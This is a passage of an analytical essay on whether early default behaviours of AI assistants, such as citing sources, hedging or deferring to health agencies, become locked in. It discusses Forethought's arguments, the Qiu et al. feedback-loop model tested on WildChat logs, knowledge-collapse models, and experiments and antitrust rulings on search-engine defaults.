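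Even so, Forethought expects this force to be weak for behavior that is easy to notice and describe, since a developer can write training examples against it. Leaving out citations and ending every medical answer with "talk to your doctor" are both behaviors of that kind. Source deference is harder to spot, because a model that treats a health agency's statement as final may look well informed. It seems closer to the abstract attitudes that Forethought thinks could be hard to change quickly.

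*Institutional inertia* comes from what a company has already invested in its rules. Lawyers, engineers and executives had to agree on them, and the training process may depend on them. The company also knows their faults from billions of conversations, but doesn't yet know the faults of new rules. People also get attached to what they wrote. A lawyer who approved cautious wording about medicines has little to gain from reconsidering it, and quoting an agency is easier to defend than a model's own reading of the trials. A search system that returns a short list of links may also need rebuilding before it can show how studies disagree.

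Forethought expects institutional inertia to be large, and doubts that help from AI would make rewriting the rules easy. The record so far supports this less clearly, since chatbots quickly began answering questions they used to decline. Inertia may preserve a company's written rules better than its models' behavior.

*Habituation* affects both users and the developers who build on a model. Users dislike change, and Forethought attributes OpenAI's difficulty in retiring GPT-4o, an older model, partly to users' attachment to its manner. People used to quick verdicts may also object when an assistant starts answering "nobody knows yet". But Forethought thinks software could matter more. Programs that send questions to a model often depend on a certain kind of reply, much as websites depend on standard error codes. A newsroom's tool built for a one-word verdict and two links will break if the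 model sets out conflicting studies instead. A hospital's tool might likewise depend on every answer following national guidelines.

This source of inertia does not affect uses that do not exist yet, and Forethought suggests that the most important uses may still be to come. It is also the source most directly relevant to whether institutions build on a default.

*Public norms* are the last source. If people know that assistants are impartial, and know that others know it, a company that made its assistant partial would face protests and lose customers. Forethought expects this to protect mainly the behavior that the public thinks is good. The public probably approves of citing sources, so a developer who dropped citations would have to explain why. There is no such consensus on hedging, which some readers consider honest and others evasive. Deference to a health agency could become a partisan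 issue, and then either increasing or reducing it would look like taking sides.

Forethought says the strength of this force is undetermined. The force would grow if fewer companies trained leading models or if model specs became political documents, and weaken if models became more varied. Models now vary a good deal, as the split verdicts in Lenz's test showed, so assistants don't yet share a way of settling disputes that the public could insist on.

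### Competition and users' instructions

In *The importance of AI character*, also written for Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) give the strongest case against early choices mattering, then argue against it. Competition for users, public approval and power may leave companies little say in how their assistants behave. It may push all of them toward the same maximally helpful assistant, or toward assistants that each customer can adjust. Users' instructions leave companies even less say. Where someone can check the answer, an assistant either gives it or doesn't, and people who dislike the assistant's manner can ignore it, change the instructions or fine-tune the model. Together, these pressures would erase the effect of whatever a company chose early on.

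The argument that competition will correct bad defaults is strongest when users can discover an assistant's mistakes. A voter who arrives at a closed polling station because a chatbot gave the wrong date has a reason to try another chatbot. But on many disputed questions, users get no such feedback. Someone who drinks a glass of wine a day for 30 years cannot tell from their own heart health whether the assistant was right about the risk. Missing qualifications are just as hard to notice, and good citations don't guarantee accuracy. On questions like these, competition rewards answers that seem right, and a confident tone may be enough to make them seem so. Competition could then keep a bad default in place even without inertia.

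Users can override a default by asking for the studies on both sides, but the default still applies when they don't ask. MacAskill and Davidson observe that people often give an AI a task without knowing exactly what they want, and would accept many kinds of answer.

They also reply that the constraints are loose, since Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok differ and all of them survive. Lenz found wide differences in how often models give flat verdicts, which supports this. And some improvements cost a company almost nothing, such as adding "as of last year" or "in England" to an answer. These are good reasons to think that developers have a choice, but not that the choice will last, because a developer who is free to pick a default this year can change it next year.

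The case for lasting effects depends on the claim that several stable outcomes are possible. On this view, the public has no firm expectations of AI yet, the assistants people use first will shape the expectations they form, and companies will then build assistants to meet those expectations. One public might want a verdict and find a list of studies evasive, while another might distrust any verdict that came without evidence. Each would reward the developers who satisfied it.

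Early defaults could plausibly last, but MacAskill and Davidson have no data showing that they will. Their examples of malleable opinion are nuclear power, DDT and facial recognition, and attitudes to all three changed a great deal. If early assistants can shape what people expect, later ones may be able to reshape it. A default also lasts as an equilibrium only if people care what others do. Colleagues who must agree on the wording of a leaflet do care, but someone checking a fact alone at home mostly doesn't. Early defaults are therefore more likely to last in shared documents and institutions than in private use.

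### How long the effects could last

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, addresses the broadest form of the objection that effects fade, which holds that almost nothing people do now, short of causing extinction, will predictably change the very distant future. History seems to support this view, since civilization has constantly changed. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball still settles in one slot. Past rulers died, could not fix the next generation's values and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes, but advanced AI might remove those limits.

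For example, a dominant power could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, store copies in several places, and reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted. Even a short period of control might be enough, because leaders who secured ten years in power could use them to secure 20 more, and then 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He is not confident that this will happen, but he expects the variance in how valuable the future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity.

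MacAskill's subject is values and power, so his argument would apply only indirectly to how assistants answer factual questions. A constitution of this kind could name the bodies whose findings count as fact, and whoever enforced it would then also enforce assistants' deference to those bodies. He also imagines people altering their own minds so that no evidence could change a favored belief. Both possibilities depend on technology that nobody has yet, and the constitution would also require someone powerful who wants it to last. Probably no one would go to such lengths to preserve how assistants hedge about wine, but a government could easily want to remain the authority to which they defer.

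Some of the answers that a norm for settling facts produces will turn out to be wrong in ways that people notice, whereas a society can keep its values for centuries without any observation contradicting them. This should shorten the life of a bad factual norm, as long as people remain free to compare it with others. Inertia can still preserve a norm for a long time. The QWERTY layout, for example, has outlived the kind of typewriter that Sholes built it for by about a century.

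## A mathematical model of lock-in and its test on chat logs

The case for lasting defaults has so far rested on comparisons with keyboards, markets and company habits. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical model. It describes a *feedback loop* in which models learn from people, people learn from models, and the next models learn from those people. The paper argues that this loop can make a whole population confident of something false. The result would be *lock-in*, an extreme form of entrenchment in which new evidence can hardly change a belief. The paper supports this argument with a proof, a simulation and a test on a year of ChatGPT conversations. The proof explains well how people could mistake their own views for outside confirmation, but the evidence that this is happening is thin.

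### How the loop works

Suppose one AI and N − 1 people all want to estimate the same number, such as how much a daily glass of wine changes the risk of heart disease. In every round, each of these N agents makes a measurement that is right on average but has random error. Each agent averages its own measurements to get a *private estimate*, which nobody else sees. It also combines this estimate with what it hears from others to form an *aggregate belief*, which it reports.

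Every belief has a *precision*, a measure of confidence equal to one divided by its variance. An agent combines two beliefs by averaging them, weighted by precision, and adding their precisions. Suppose a user's own evidence points to a 10% lower risk, with a precision of 4, and the assistant reports a 20% lower risk, with a precision of 12. If she gives the assistant a trust weight of 0.5, she counts its precision as 6. Her new belief is a risk reduction of (4 × 10 + 6 × 20) / 10 = 16%, with a precision of 10. This is a sensible way to combine two independent sources.

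The model has two trust weights. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, which represents how strongly developers train the AI on what users think. Each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and a weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. In this version, people do not talk to one another.

The user and the assistant are not independent sources. The assistant has already learned from the user, so its answer includes her own evidence. She takes the answer as outside confirmation and becomes more confident. The assistant then learns from her increased confidence and passes it on to all the other users, who make the same mistake, so each person counts the same evidence repeatedly.

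Whether this gets out of hand depends on how much confidence comes back after one trip around the loop. If each person holds one unit of confidence, the AI receives (N − 1)λ₁ units in total. Each person then counts the AI's confidence at a rate of λ₂, so each unit returns as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. When this factor is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and new measurements prevail. When it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence grows by only one measurement per person per round, so new measurements soon stop mattering. The condition for lock-in is therefore:

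(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and one AI, N is 101, and small changes in trust make a large difference:

| Both trust weights | Round-trip factor | One unit of confidence after ten trips | Where beliefs end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 | About a millionth | On the truth |
| 0.10 | 100 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 1.00 | 1 | On the truth, but with too much confidence |
| 0.15 | 100 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25 | About 3,300 | On a false value |

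Qiu and colleagues ran the equations 15 times at each of three factors close to the threshold. At a factor of 0.9 the beliefs approached the truth, and at 1.1 every run settled on a false value.

They consider the condition fairly weak, since weights just above 0.1 are enough with 100 users, and just above 0.001 with a million. But they note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and the AI might do the same. If training amounts to averaging the users, each user gets a weight of 1/(N − 1). The number of users then cancels out, and lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1, meaning people trust the assistant's belief more than their own. That is plausible on subjects users know little about, but it is a much stronger condition than a weight above 0.1.

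### What the theorem proves

The theorem as printed is about the wrong quantity. It states that above the threshold, the private estimate has zero probability of converging on the truth. But the private estimate is the average of a person's own measurements, which the trust weights don't affect, so by the law of large numbers it converges on the truth whatever the AI does. The proof in the appendix is about the aggregate belief, which is presumably what the theorem was meant to cover. Read that way, the theorem means that above the threshold, a person's belief won't converge on the truth even though the average of their own measurements does.

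The proof also shows only that the error never disappears, not that it is large. For 100 users with both weights at 0.15, the model's equations give a lasting error of about 6% of the typical error in a single measurement, so the users would be very nearly right, though far too confident. The error is so small because the first few rounds already pool measurements from 100 people, whose mistakes mostly cancel out.

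The model assumes that measurement errors are independent, but larger errors could arise if the early measurements shared a flaw. Early studies of drinking, for instance, might all have counted former drinkers as nondrinkers. A loop above the threshold would preserve the resulting bias, and a good later trial would barely change anyone's mind.

Staying below the threshold also limits how much people learn from one another. With weights of 0.05, the loop is harmless largely because they learn so little. Each person ends up only 1.4 times as confident as her own measurements justify, although the assistant has input from 99 other people.

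### What the model leaves out

The agents in the model keep receiving similar measurements but never run a decisive test or look up a document. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion, could pull beliefs away from lock-in, but they leave open how strong these forces are. Full Fact's trial offers a small example, since several assistants corrected themselves once a fact check was online.

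The trust weights are also fixed in the main version. The appendix lets trust vary slowly over time and between people, but the proof still requires the round-trip factor to stay above 1. If people lost faith in the assistant and the factor fell to 0.25, inflated confidence would shrink by three quarters on each round trip, and a 3,300-fold excess would be gone after about six. So although the paper defines lock-in as irreversible, lock-in in its model lasts only while people keep trusting the assistant.

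Trust could also rise. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant that stays close to a user's views earns more trust, gets more use and so gains more influence. On questions like how wine affects the heart, where users rarely discover the assistant's errors, trust seems more likely to rise than to fall.

Finally, the model includes only one AI. Suppose the 100 users are divided equally among four assistants, each of which learns only from its own users. With weights of 0.15, the factor in each loop is 25 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.56, and lock-in no longer occurs. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also concludes that variety among models helps. But if all four assistants learned from all 100 users, for example through shared web text, the factor would return to 2.25.

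The assumption of double counting has some experimental support, at least for language models. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models reports labeled as either new observations or relays of old ones. Even after the models were trained on correct answers, eight relays of old evidence shifted their estimates by about as much as a move from 50% to 73%. Training that specifically penalized such shifts cut them by about 90% and also reduced drift in a simulated loop with people.

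Huang and colleagues supplied the origin of every report. Ordinary web text often omits this, but an assistant that names its sources gives readers some of it. Two people who receive the same verdict without a source may think they have two sources between them, but if both can cite the same health agency, they can see that they have only one.

### A simulation with models in place of people

In the simulation, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of a small OpenAI model play people with opinions, and another copy play an expert whom they consulted. The expert had no knowledge of its own and took its views from the group. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds:

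- whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's first election
- whether population decline is good for future generations
- whether the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by staying on the Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis

A stronger model rated every opinion from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end. On all four topics, the group converged on a view near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, opinions were split at first and averaged about 0.5, but after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. The pattern held across eight runs.

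The instructions may have caused some of this. They told agents to take an "unambiguous stance" and forbade them to call the issue complex, which would discourage middle positions. They also told the expert to choose one of the existing opinions, so a view that lost all its supporters was unlikely to return. Even so, some agents drifted toward hedged statements, such as that discourse had worsened because of a mix of social, political and media factors. A loop like this might therefore spread hedging as well as extreme opinions.

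The topics are mostly matters of judgment, and the agents never receive new evidence, so the simulation cannot show a group holding on to a belief that the facts contradict. Another reason for caution is an earlier design in which simulated users edited a shared list of 100 statements with help from an AI tutor. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the whole list. The effect vanished when Qiu and colleagues stopped cutting the list to 100 items. They concluded that the cutting had probably caused it, dropped the design and reported the failure.

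### The test on real conversations

For evidence about real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT's models in return for their data. The dataset covered 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, used a model to extract concepts from the rest, and arranged 5.4 million concepts in a tree with specific ideas at the bottom and broad categories at the top. Their main analysis covered only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden.

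The diversity measure takes pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. The score is close to 1 when the pairs usually share only a very large branch, which means people are discussing unrelated things, and 0 when everyone mentions the same concept.

One prediction was that diversity would fall over time. On value-laden concepts, it fell among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5, and both changes were statistically significant. On all concepts together, it fell for both groups. The paper suggests that people may have moved certain tasks from one model to the other, but calls this explanation incomplete.

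The other prediction was that the trend would bend downward whenever OpenAI updated a model, since the new version would have learned from more recent human data. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the date of an update suggests that the update caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three updates with enough data. The results for one of the GPT-3.5 updates were much less consistent on the alternative measures.

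A change in who was using the site could also have caused the bends. To check this, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person's messages before and after updates. All six estimates pointed toward less diversity, but only two were statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.03, which is fairly weak evidence given six tests. The main measure had a p-value of 0.07, and another had 0.98.

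Even a real bend would not prove the loop exists. An updated model may be better at some tasks and worse at others, so people may bring it different questions without having absorbed anyone's beliefs. The measure also tracks the topics people discuss rather than their beliefs, so two users who both ask about abortion add little to diversity, even if they disagree completely. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage, say they do not know why the drops occurred, and propose randomized experiments.

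Nobody appears to have repeated the test on other logs, but two studies from 2026 are relevant. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a larger version of WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and found that WildChat contains unusually many expert users and a lot of automated use. In the Copilot data, individuals barely changed their habits. The population's habits changed about three times as much, mainly because new users differed from earlier ones.

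So a change in the mix of users is a serious alternative explanation for the bends. Tracking individual users was meant to rule it out, but that part of the study produced the weakest results. It may also be less reliable than it looks. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, which can confuse one user with another.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied 7,955 WildChat users and found that their ways of phrasing requests settled within a few sessions. But when people switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they started trying new phrasings again. A new model can evidently loosen habits as well as reinforce them. This doesn't directly contradict the test of the lock-in model, because the study measured wording rather than topics, and choosing a different model is not the same as receiving an update.

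### Other ways for knowledge to go wrong

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models people who prefer the cheaper way to learn but don't count evidence twice. The model represents knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Each of 25 people can pay full price for a sample from the whole distribution, much like doing research in an archive, or buy a cheaper AI sample from the middle only. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. People earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so they have some reason to seek out neglected ideas.

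Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. The paper describes the last two as 2.3 and 3.2 times as far from the truth, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09. People who quickly noticed the value of neglected ideas did better.

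The collapse depends on new generations assuming that the knowledge they inherit is all there is. Without generational turnover, public knowledge still lost its tails, but the loss did not get worse over time. Peterson presents the collapse as a human counterpart of model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose the rarer parts of what they learned. On a disputed question, a minority finding that no summary mentions might disappear first. In Qiu and colleagues' model, by contrast, people could see every finding and still be too sure of the average.

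*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a loop much closer to that of Qiu and colleagues, but it becomes dangerous at a different point. Each person starts with one piece of private evidence, then repeatedly averages what they hear from other people with what an AI reports. The AI learns from an average of people's beliefs. Everyone eventually agrees, and the test is how far their shared belief is from the average of all the original evidence.

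In this model, the outcome depends on how quickly the AI updates. If it updates too fast, it keeps learning from beliefs it has just shaped, and almost no way of weighting its training data improves learning across the full range of social networks in the model. If it updates slowly enough, some weightings do. Specialized AIs that learn from the people who know each topic always improve learning. This model therefore implies that a developer worried about lock-in should retrain less often, while the other implies that the developer should try to limit users' trust in the AI. There is no good data yet for choosing between the two models.

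*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* adds another mechanism: people who work something out for themselves also contribute to general knowledge, and AI advice replaces that effort. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains that in this model, moderately accurate AI can help on balance, but very accurate AI can do more harm than good. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that knowledge collapse depends on how much effort people actually give up, which the model does not measure, and on the increasingly doubtful assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge.

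### If the shared quantity were a standard of proof

These models are mainly about what people know or believe, whereas a norm for settling disputes is about how they decide what to believe. A population could be wrong about wine and still have excellent standards of evidence. The model of Qiu and colleagues could be adapted to such norms by treating its shared number as a standard of proof, where 0 means accepting an assistant's verdict and 1 means insisting on seeing the studies.

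There would then be no true value for measurements to approach. People would learn that their standard was too low only when they caught an error it had let through. They would have much less new evidence than in the original model, where such evidence corrects beliefs below the threshold.

Repetition would also be evidence about a norm, because a norm consists partly of what others accept. You learn something about the norm when you hear that your colleagues accept an assistant's verdict, whereas you learn nothing new about heart disease when an assistant repeats your own view of it. An employee who repeats the assistant's answer because her office expects it has not miscounted any evidence, so labeling the origin of each report, which helped in Huang and colleagues' experiment, would not change her mind.

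Such a model would also need links between people. Suppose everyone gives colleagues' beliefs weights that add up to *c*. By the same equations, lock-in then occurs when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ + *c* is greater than 1. With 100 users and λ₁ and λ₂ both at 0.05, the assistant contributes only 0.25, but any *c* above 0.75 would cause lock-in. If *c* alone were above 1, a standard could lock in even if developers stopped training on what users think.

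Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) similarly argue in *Technohybridism* that people and institutions can turn a machine's phrasing into a norm by reusing it, even if nobody retrains the machine. Their paper is conceptual and does not test this. Chat logs like WildChat could not test it either, because they record what people ask of an assistant, not what they demand of one another. A better test would follow workplaces as an assistant's default changed and record whether colleagues still asked to see the studies behind a claim.

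## Search engines: default settings and first results

Economists have already run a similar experiment on web search. They changed people's default search engine and tracked their behavior for two months, though they followed individuals rather than workplaces.

Search has two defaults that are easy to confuse. The first is the engine a browser uses when someone types a question into the address bar, and the second is the order of the results, which determines the link or answer a person sees first. The default engine is like the assistant that comes installed on a phone, while the order of the results is closer to an assistant's default behavior because it affects what people read about a disputed fact.

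### Why people stay with Google

Google handles about 90% of web searches worldwide. It may be the best engine, but people may also underestimate its rivals, find switching a nuisance, or never think about switching. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, designed an experiment to tell these explanations apart. In spring 2024 they recruited desktop users in the United States through Prolific, an online survey panel, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that logged their searches. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's criteria and kept the extension to the end. About 96% of them used Google, and the rest used Microsoft's Bing.

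The researchers assigned the Google users to four groups at random:

| Group | People | What happened | Bing's later share of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | 52 | Saw instructions about bookmarks | About 1% |
| **Active choice** | 149 | Had to say which engine they wanted, then set it | 2.5% |
| **Switch bonus** | 1,059 | Got an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then had to choose | 22% |
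| **Default change** | 136 | Got an offer of $10 to use Bing for two days, then heard no more about it | 40% |

The last two shares include people who turned the money down. The switch bonus figure leaves out people whose Bing pages the researchers had altered.

People in the active choice group, who had to think about which search engine to use and got help with the settings, behaved almost the same as the control group. Only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing, and an earlier version of *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) put the rise in Bing's share at 1.1 percentage points. Most Google users evidently stay because they think Google is better.

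The switch bonus group shows how much that opinion depends on never having tried Bing. Its members made the same unpaid choice with the same help, but after using Bing for two weeks. Of those who had switched for $10, 33% kept Bing as their search engine. In an exit survey, 66% of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. These reasons have similar effects on market share, but the difference matters for the study of norms because finding Bing better than expected corrects a mistake, while getting used to it forms a new habit.

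People in the default change group also used Bing, but nobody asked them to choose again. If they had all been paying attention, those who preferred Google would have gone back to it, but many didn't. Of the people still using Bing two months later, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep it. The gap between 40% and 22% is partly because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one. But even among people who took the money, Bing's final share was higher in the default change group (46%) than in the switch bonus group (35%).

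Allcott and colleagues put these comparisons into a model. Let φ be the fraction of people who never reconsider their default, and let *S* be the fraction who would pick the other engine given what they believe about it and the trouble of switching. The other engine's share is then:

(1 − φ) × *S*

They estimate that 34% of users (φ) are inattentive and stay with the default, and that the trouble of switching is worth less than half a cent per two weeks. They also estimate that 18% of people who use Google's Chrome browser would prefer Bing if they knew how good it was. If all Chrome users knew this, Bing's share would be 0.66 × 18%, or about 12%, with Google as the default. With Bing as the default, it would also keep the inattentive users, and its share would be 34% + 0.66 × 18%, or about 46%. The users and their knowledge are the same in both cases, so the default alone accounts for the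 difference of 34 percentage points.

Experience and attention also reinforce each other. In the model, Bing starts with 1.3% of Chrome users. Making everyone choose a search engine raises this to 2.7%, correcting their beliefs raises it to 11.8%, and doing both raises it to 18%. Small changes in belief have large effects because many people hardly care which engine they use. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31% during the two paid weeks, although $25 raised it only to 74%.

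Bing users showed no sign of a similar mistake. When they had to choose a search engine, Google's share of their searches rose from 3.8% to 18%, and paying them to use Google for two weeks did not raise it further. They probably knew Google already. This part of the experiment had only 65 people, but the result fits the idea that unfamiliarity with other search engines mostly benefits the most popular one.

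The participants were paid survey takers using desktop computers, and changing a default may be harder on a phone. They were also younger and better educated than American adults in general. Three of the authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had consulted for Google in litigation. Still, the point about untested beliefs should apply to assistants. Someone who has only received one-line verdicts has little idea what getting the studies instead would be like, and may say they prefer verdicts for the same reason Google users said they preferred Google.

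### Choice screens and the case against Google

After a 2018 ruling by European Union regulators, Google began showing Android users in the EU and three neighboring countries a choice screen, which asks them to pick a search engine. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) estimates that the European measures reduced Google's market share by less than one percentage point, while similar measures in Russia and Turkey reduced it by more than ten.

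The details of the remedies explain some of this difference. Decarolis and colleagues describe, in an appendix, the version of the European screen that began in April 2019. It appeared when someone first opened Google's app store after an update, and it offered search apps and browsers in addition to those already on the phone, so a person could pick a rival and still have Google's app. The remedies also reached different numbers of users in different markets. Russia has a well-known search engine of its own, Yandex, so many Russians would have been choosing between two products they knew. The alternatives were less familiar in most of Europe, and Allcott and colleagues' results suggest that people rarely choose an engine they haven't tried.

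Allcott and colleagues simulated three remedies for the American desktop market, where Google starts with about 89%:

- A choice screen on Chrome would lower Google's share by 1.3 points.
- Making Bing the default in every browser would lower it by 39 points, but users would be worse off by about $73 a year each, because many who strongly prefer Google would never switch back.
- Making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people to choose would lower it by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

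The last remedy would be hard to carry out, as the paper notes, but it suggests a better way to find out whether people like an assistant's default. Asking users whether they would like longer answers with more evidence is like offering them a choice screen. A developer would learn more by giving them such answers for two weeks and then asking.

The U.S. Department of Justice sued Google in 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) explains that Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to be the default search engine. The department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) cites the court's findings that about half of American queries passed through these defaults, that the payments reached $26.3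 billion in 2021, and that "many users do not know that there is a default search engine."

According to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, Google argues that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience. The experiment partly supports this argument. Most people preferred Google even after two weeks with Bing, but a sizable minority did not, and the default had kept them from finding that out.

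The evidence on the value of data is less helpful to the government. The court found that defaults brought Google more queries, which gave it more data, better results and more revenue, and that the revenue paid for the next round of defaults. Allcott and colleagues used Bing's logs to estimate that having all of Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches in which someone clicks the top result only from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it requires strong assumptions. If the estimate is roughly right, Google's lead depends less on its user data than on users' unfamiliarity with its rivals.

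The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) limits default deals to one year. It also bars Google from requiring phone makers to take its search app to get its app store, and requires it to share some data and search results with qualified competitors. The same restrictions on deals cover Google's generative AI products, so they will affect which assistant people find on a new phone. But Google can still pay to be the default. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) reports that yearly renegotiation is meant to give rivals, especially AI companies, a chance to compete for default placement. Renegotiation makes Apple reconsider the default every year, but it doesn't prompt Apple's customers to do so, and the experiment found that users were inattentive.

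Both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to overturn the verdict, while the government and the states want a ban on payments for default status. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the parties jointly asked for oral argument as early as December 9, 2026. The remedies could still become stricter or disappear.

### How much people trust the top result

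People also rely on the order of results. *In Google We Trust* (Pan et al., 2007) tracked the eye movements of college students as they searched with Google. Some students saw the normal results, some saw the top two swapped, and some saw the whole first page in reverse order. The students favored links near the top even when the descriptions beneath them were less relevant. Those who saw altered pages examined them more carefully but found what they were looking for less often.

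The students had good reason to trust the order of the results, since search engines usually put relevant pages first. A short experiment could not show whether they would have stopped trusting a ranking that kept putting less relevant pages first.

In a longer test within their study, Allcott and colleagues used a browser extension to secretly reverse the order of the unpaid links on every page of Bing results for about half of the Google users who accepted $10 to try Bing. People clicked links with an average rank of 1.6 when the order was normal and an average original rank of 5.1 when it was reversed.

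This falls between two extremes. People who chose by quality alone would have clicked links with an original rank of about 1.6, while people who chose by position alone on a page of ten links would have clicked links with an original rank of about 9.4. The comparison is rough, because pages vary in length and some links are equally good, but it suggests that people's behavior was about halfway between the two. The share of searches that led to a click on an unpaid link also fell, from about 34% to 27%.

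People noticed that the results were worse and gave Bing lower ratings for relevance and overall quality. The reversal lowered Bing's later share by an estimated 3.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, although the data are also consistent with a loss of up to nine points. This weakens the argument that competition will remove bad defaults, because the effect on usage was modest at most even though people could see that the product was worse.

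Users have less chance to correct a bad ranking with an AI assistant than with a search engine. If a search engine ranks a better source too low, users can still find it by scrolling down. An assistant chooses among the sources before users see the answer, so they can't find a study it left out by reading further.

### Answers on the results page

Search engines began composing answers well before chatbots did. Boxes at the top or side of the page show flight prices, local businesses or a short summary of a topic, often with text from Wikipedia. In *Market or Markets?*, Hu, Gleason and colleagues (2024) recorded the browsing of 926 Americans between August and December 2020 and detected a click after only 38% of Google result pages. Some of the other searches probably ended because the person had read enough on the page, while others may have failed or led to a reworded search.

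Boxes in search results change where people click. Hu and colleagues describe a study by Edelman and Lai (2016), which took advantage of the fact that accidental differences in search wording determined whether Google showed its flight box. When the box appeared, unpaid clicks to travel agencies fell by 55% and paid clicks rose by 65%. Hu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kim and Luca (2019), in which users preferred a box of local reviews that included competitors such as Yelp to Google's version, which showed only reviews from its own platform. A company can evidently keep a default that its users like less than an available alternative, at least for a while.

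AI summaries in search results now answer questions of every kind, including disputed questions of fact. For *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, the Pew Research Center (2025) studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

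Pew's comparison was observational, and Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of searches than others, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison, though. A link lets a reader check an answer, but if almost nobody opens it, it mainly signals that the answer has support. Readers may then come to expect citations without planning to open them, and a developer could satisfy that expectation with links that don't support the text.

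### Searching to check a false story

Teachers and fact-checkers often advise people to search online when they doubt a story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) tested this advice in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In five experiments, people judged whether news articles were true, and some of them searched online first. Searching made people more likely to believe false articles.

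The researchers also used a browser extension to collect the results some participants saw. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. This can happen when a topic is a *data void*, meaning few reliable pages about it exist and unreliable ones fill the results. Searching also consistently raised belief in true stories from low-quality sites, so people were not simply becoming worse at judging news. They seem to have taken agreement between pages as confirmation, which works well only when the pages are independent, not repeating one another.

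Timing probably matters too, because fact checks appear after a false story has spread, and a person who searches immediately may find only copies of the story. Assistants with web search had the same weakness in Full Fact's trial, where most of the major errors came before Full Fact had published its article. "Look it up" may therefore be poor advice for a new rumor, even if it is good advice for an old one. An assistant could do better by telling the user that no independent source has confirmed the story yet, though this caveat would stop being useful once one had.

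### From a search habit to a norm

The history of search supports some of the four links much better than others. An early default can persist. According to the Justice Department's brief, Google has paid Apple for exclusive default status since 2005, and the arrangement lasted more than twenty years. But contracts kept it in place, and over the same period the results page changed from a list of links to boxes and then to written summaries. Google's position lasted much longer than its way of answering, and an assistant's brand might likewise outlast its habits of hedging or citing.

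Browser makers and phone companies also came to depend on Google's payments for default placement. Mehta rejected a payment ban partly because it might harm them, even though he recognized that the payments would give them a reason to stay with Google. This is a clear case of a default becoming harder to change because others relied on it. These companies relied on it for revenue, however, and a newsroom that relies on a certain kind of answer might find change easier or harder.

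It is less clear that people kept using Google despite a better alternative, since two thirds of those who were paid $10 to switch to Bing did not keep it. The stronger evidence of entrenchment is that a third of users stay with whatever engine they are given.

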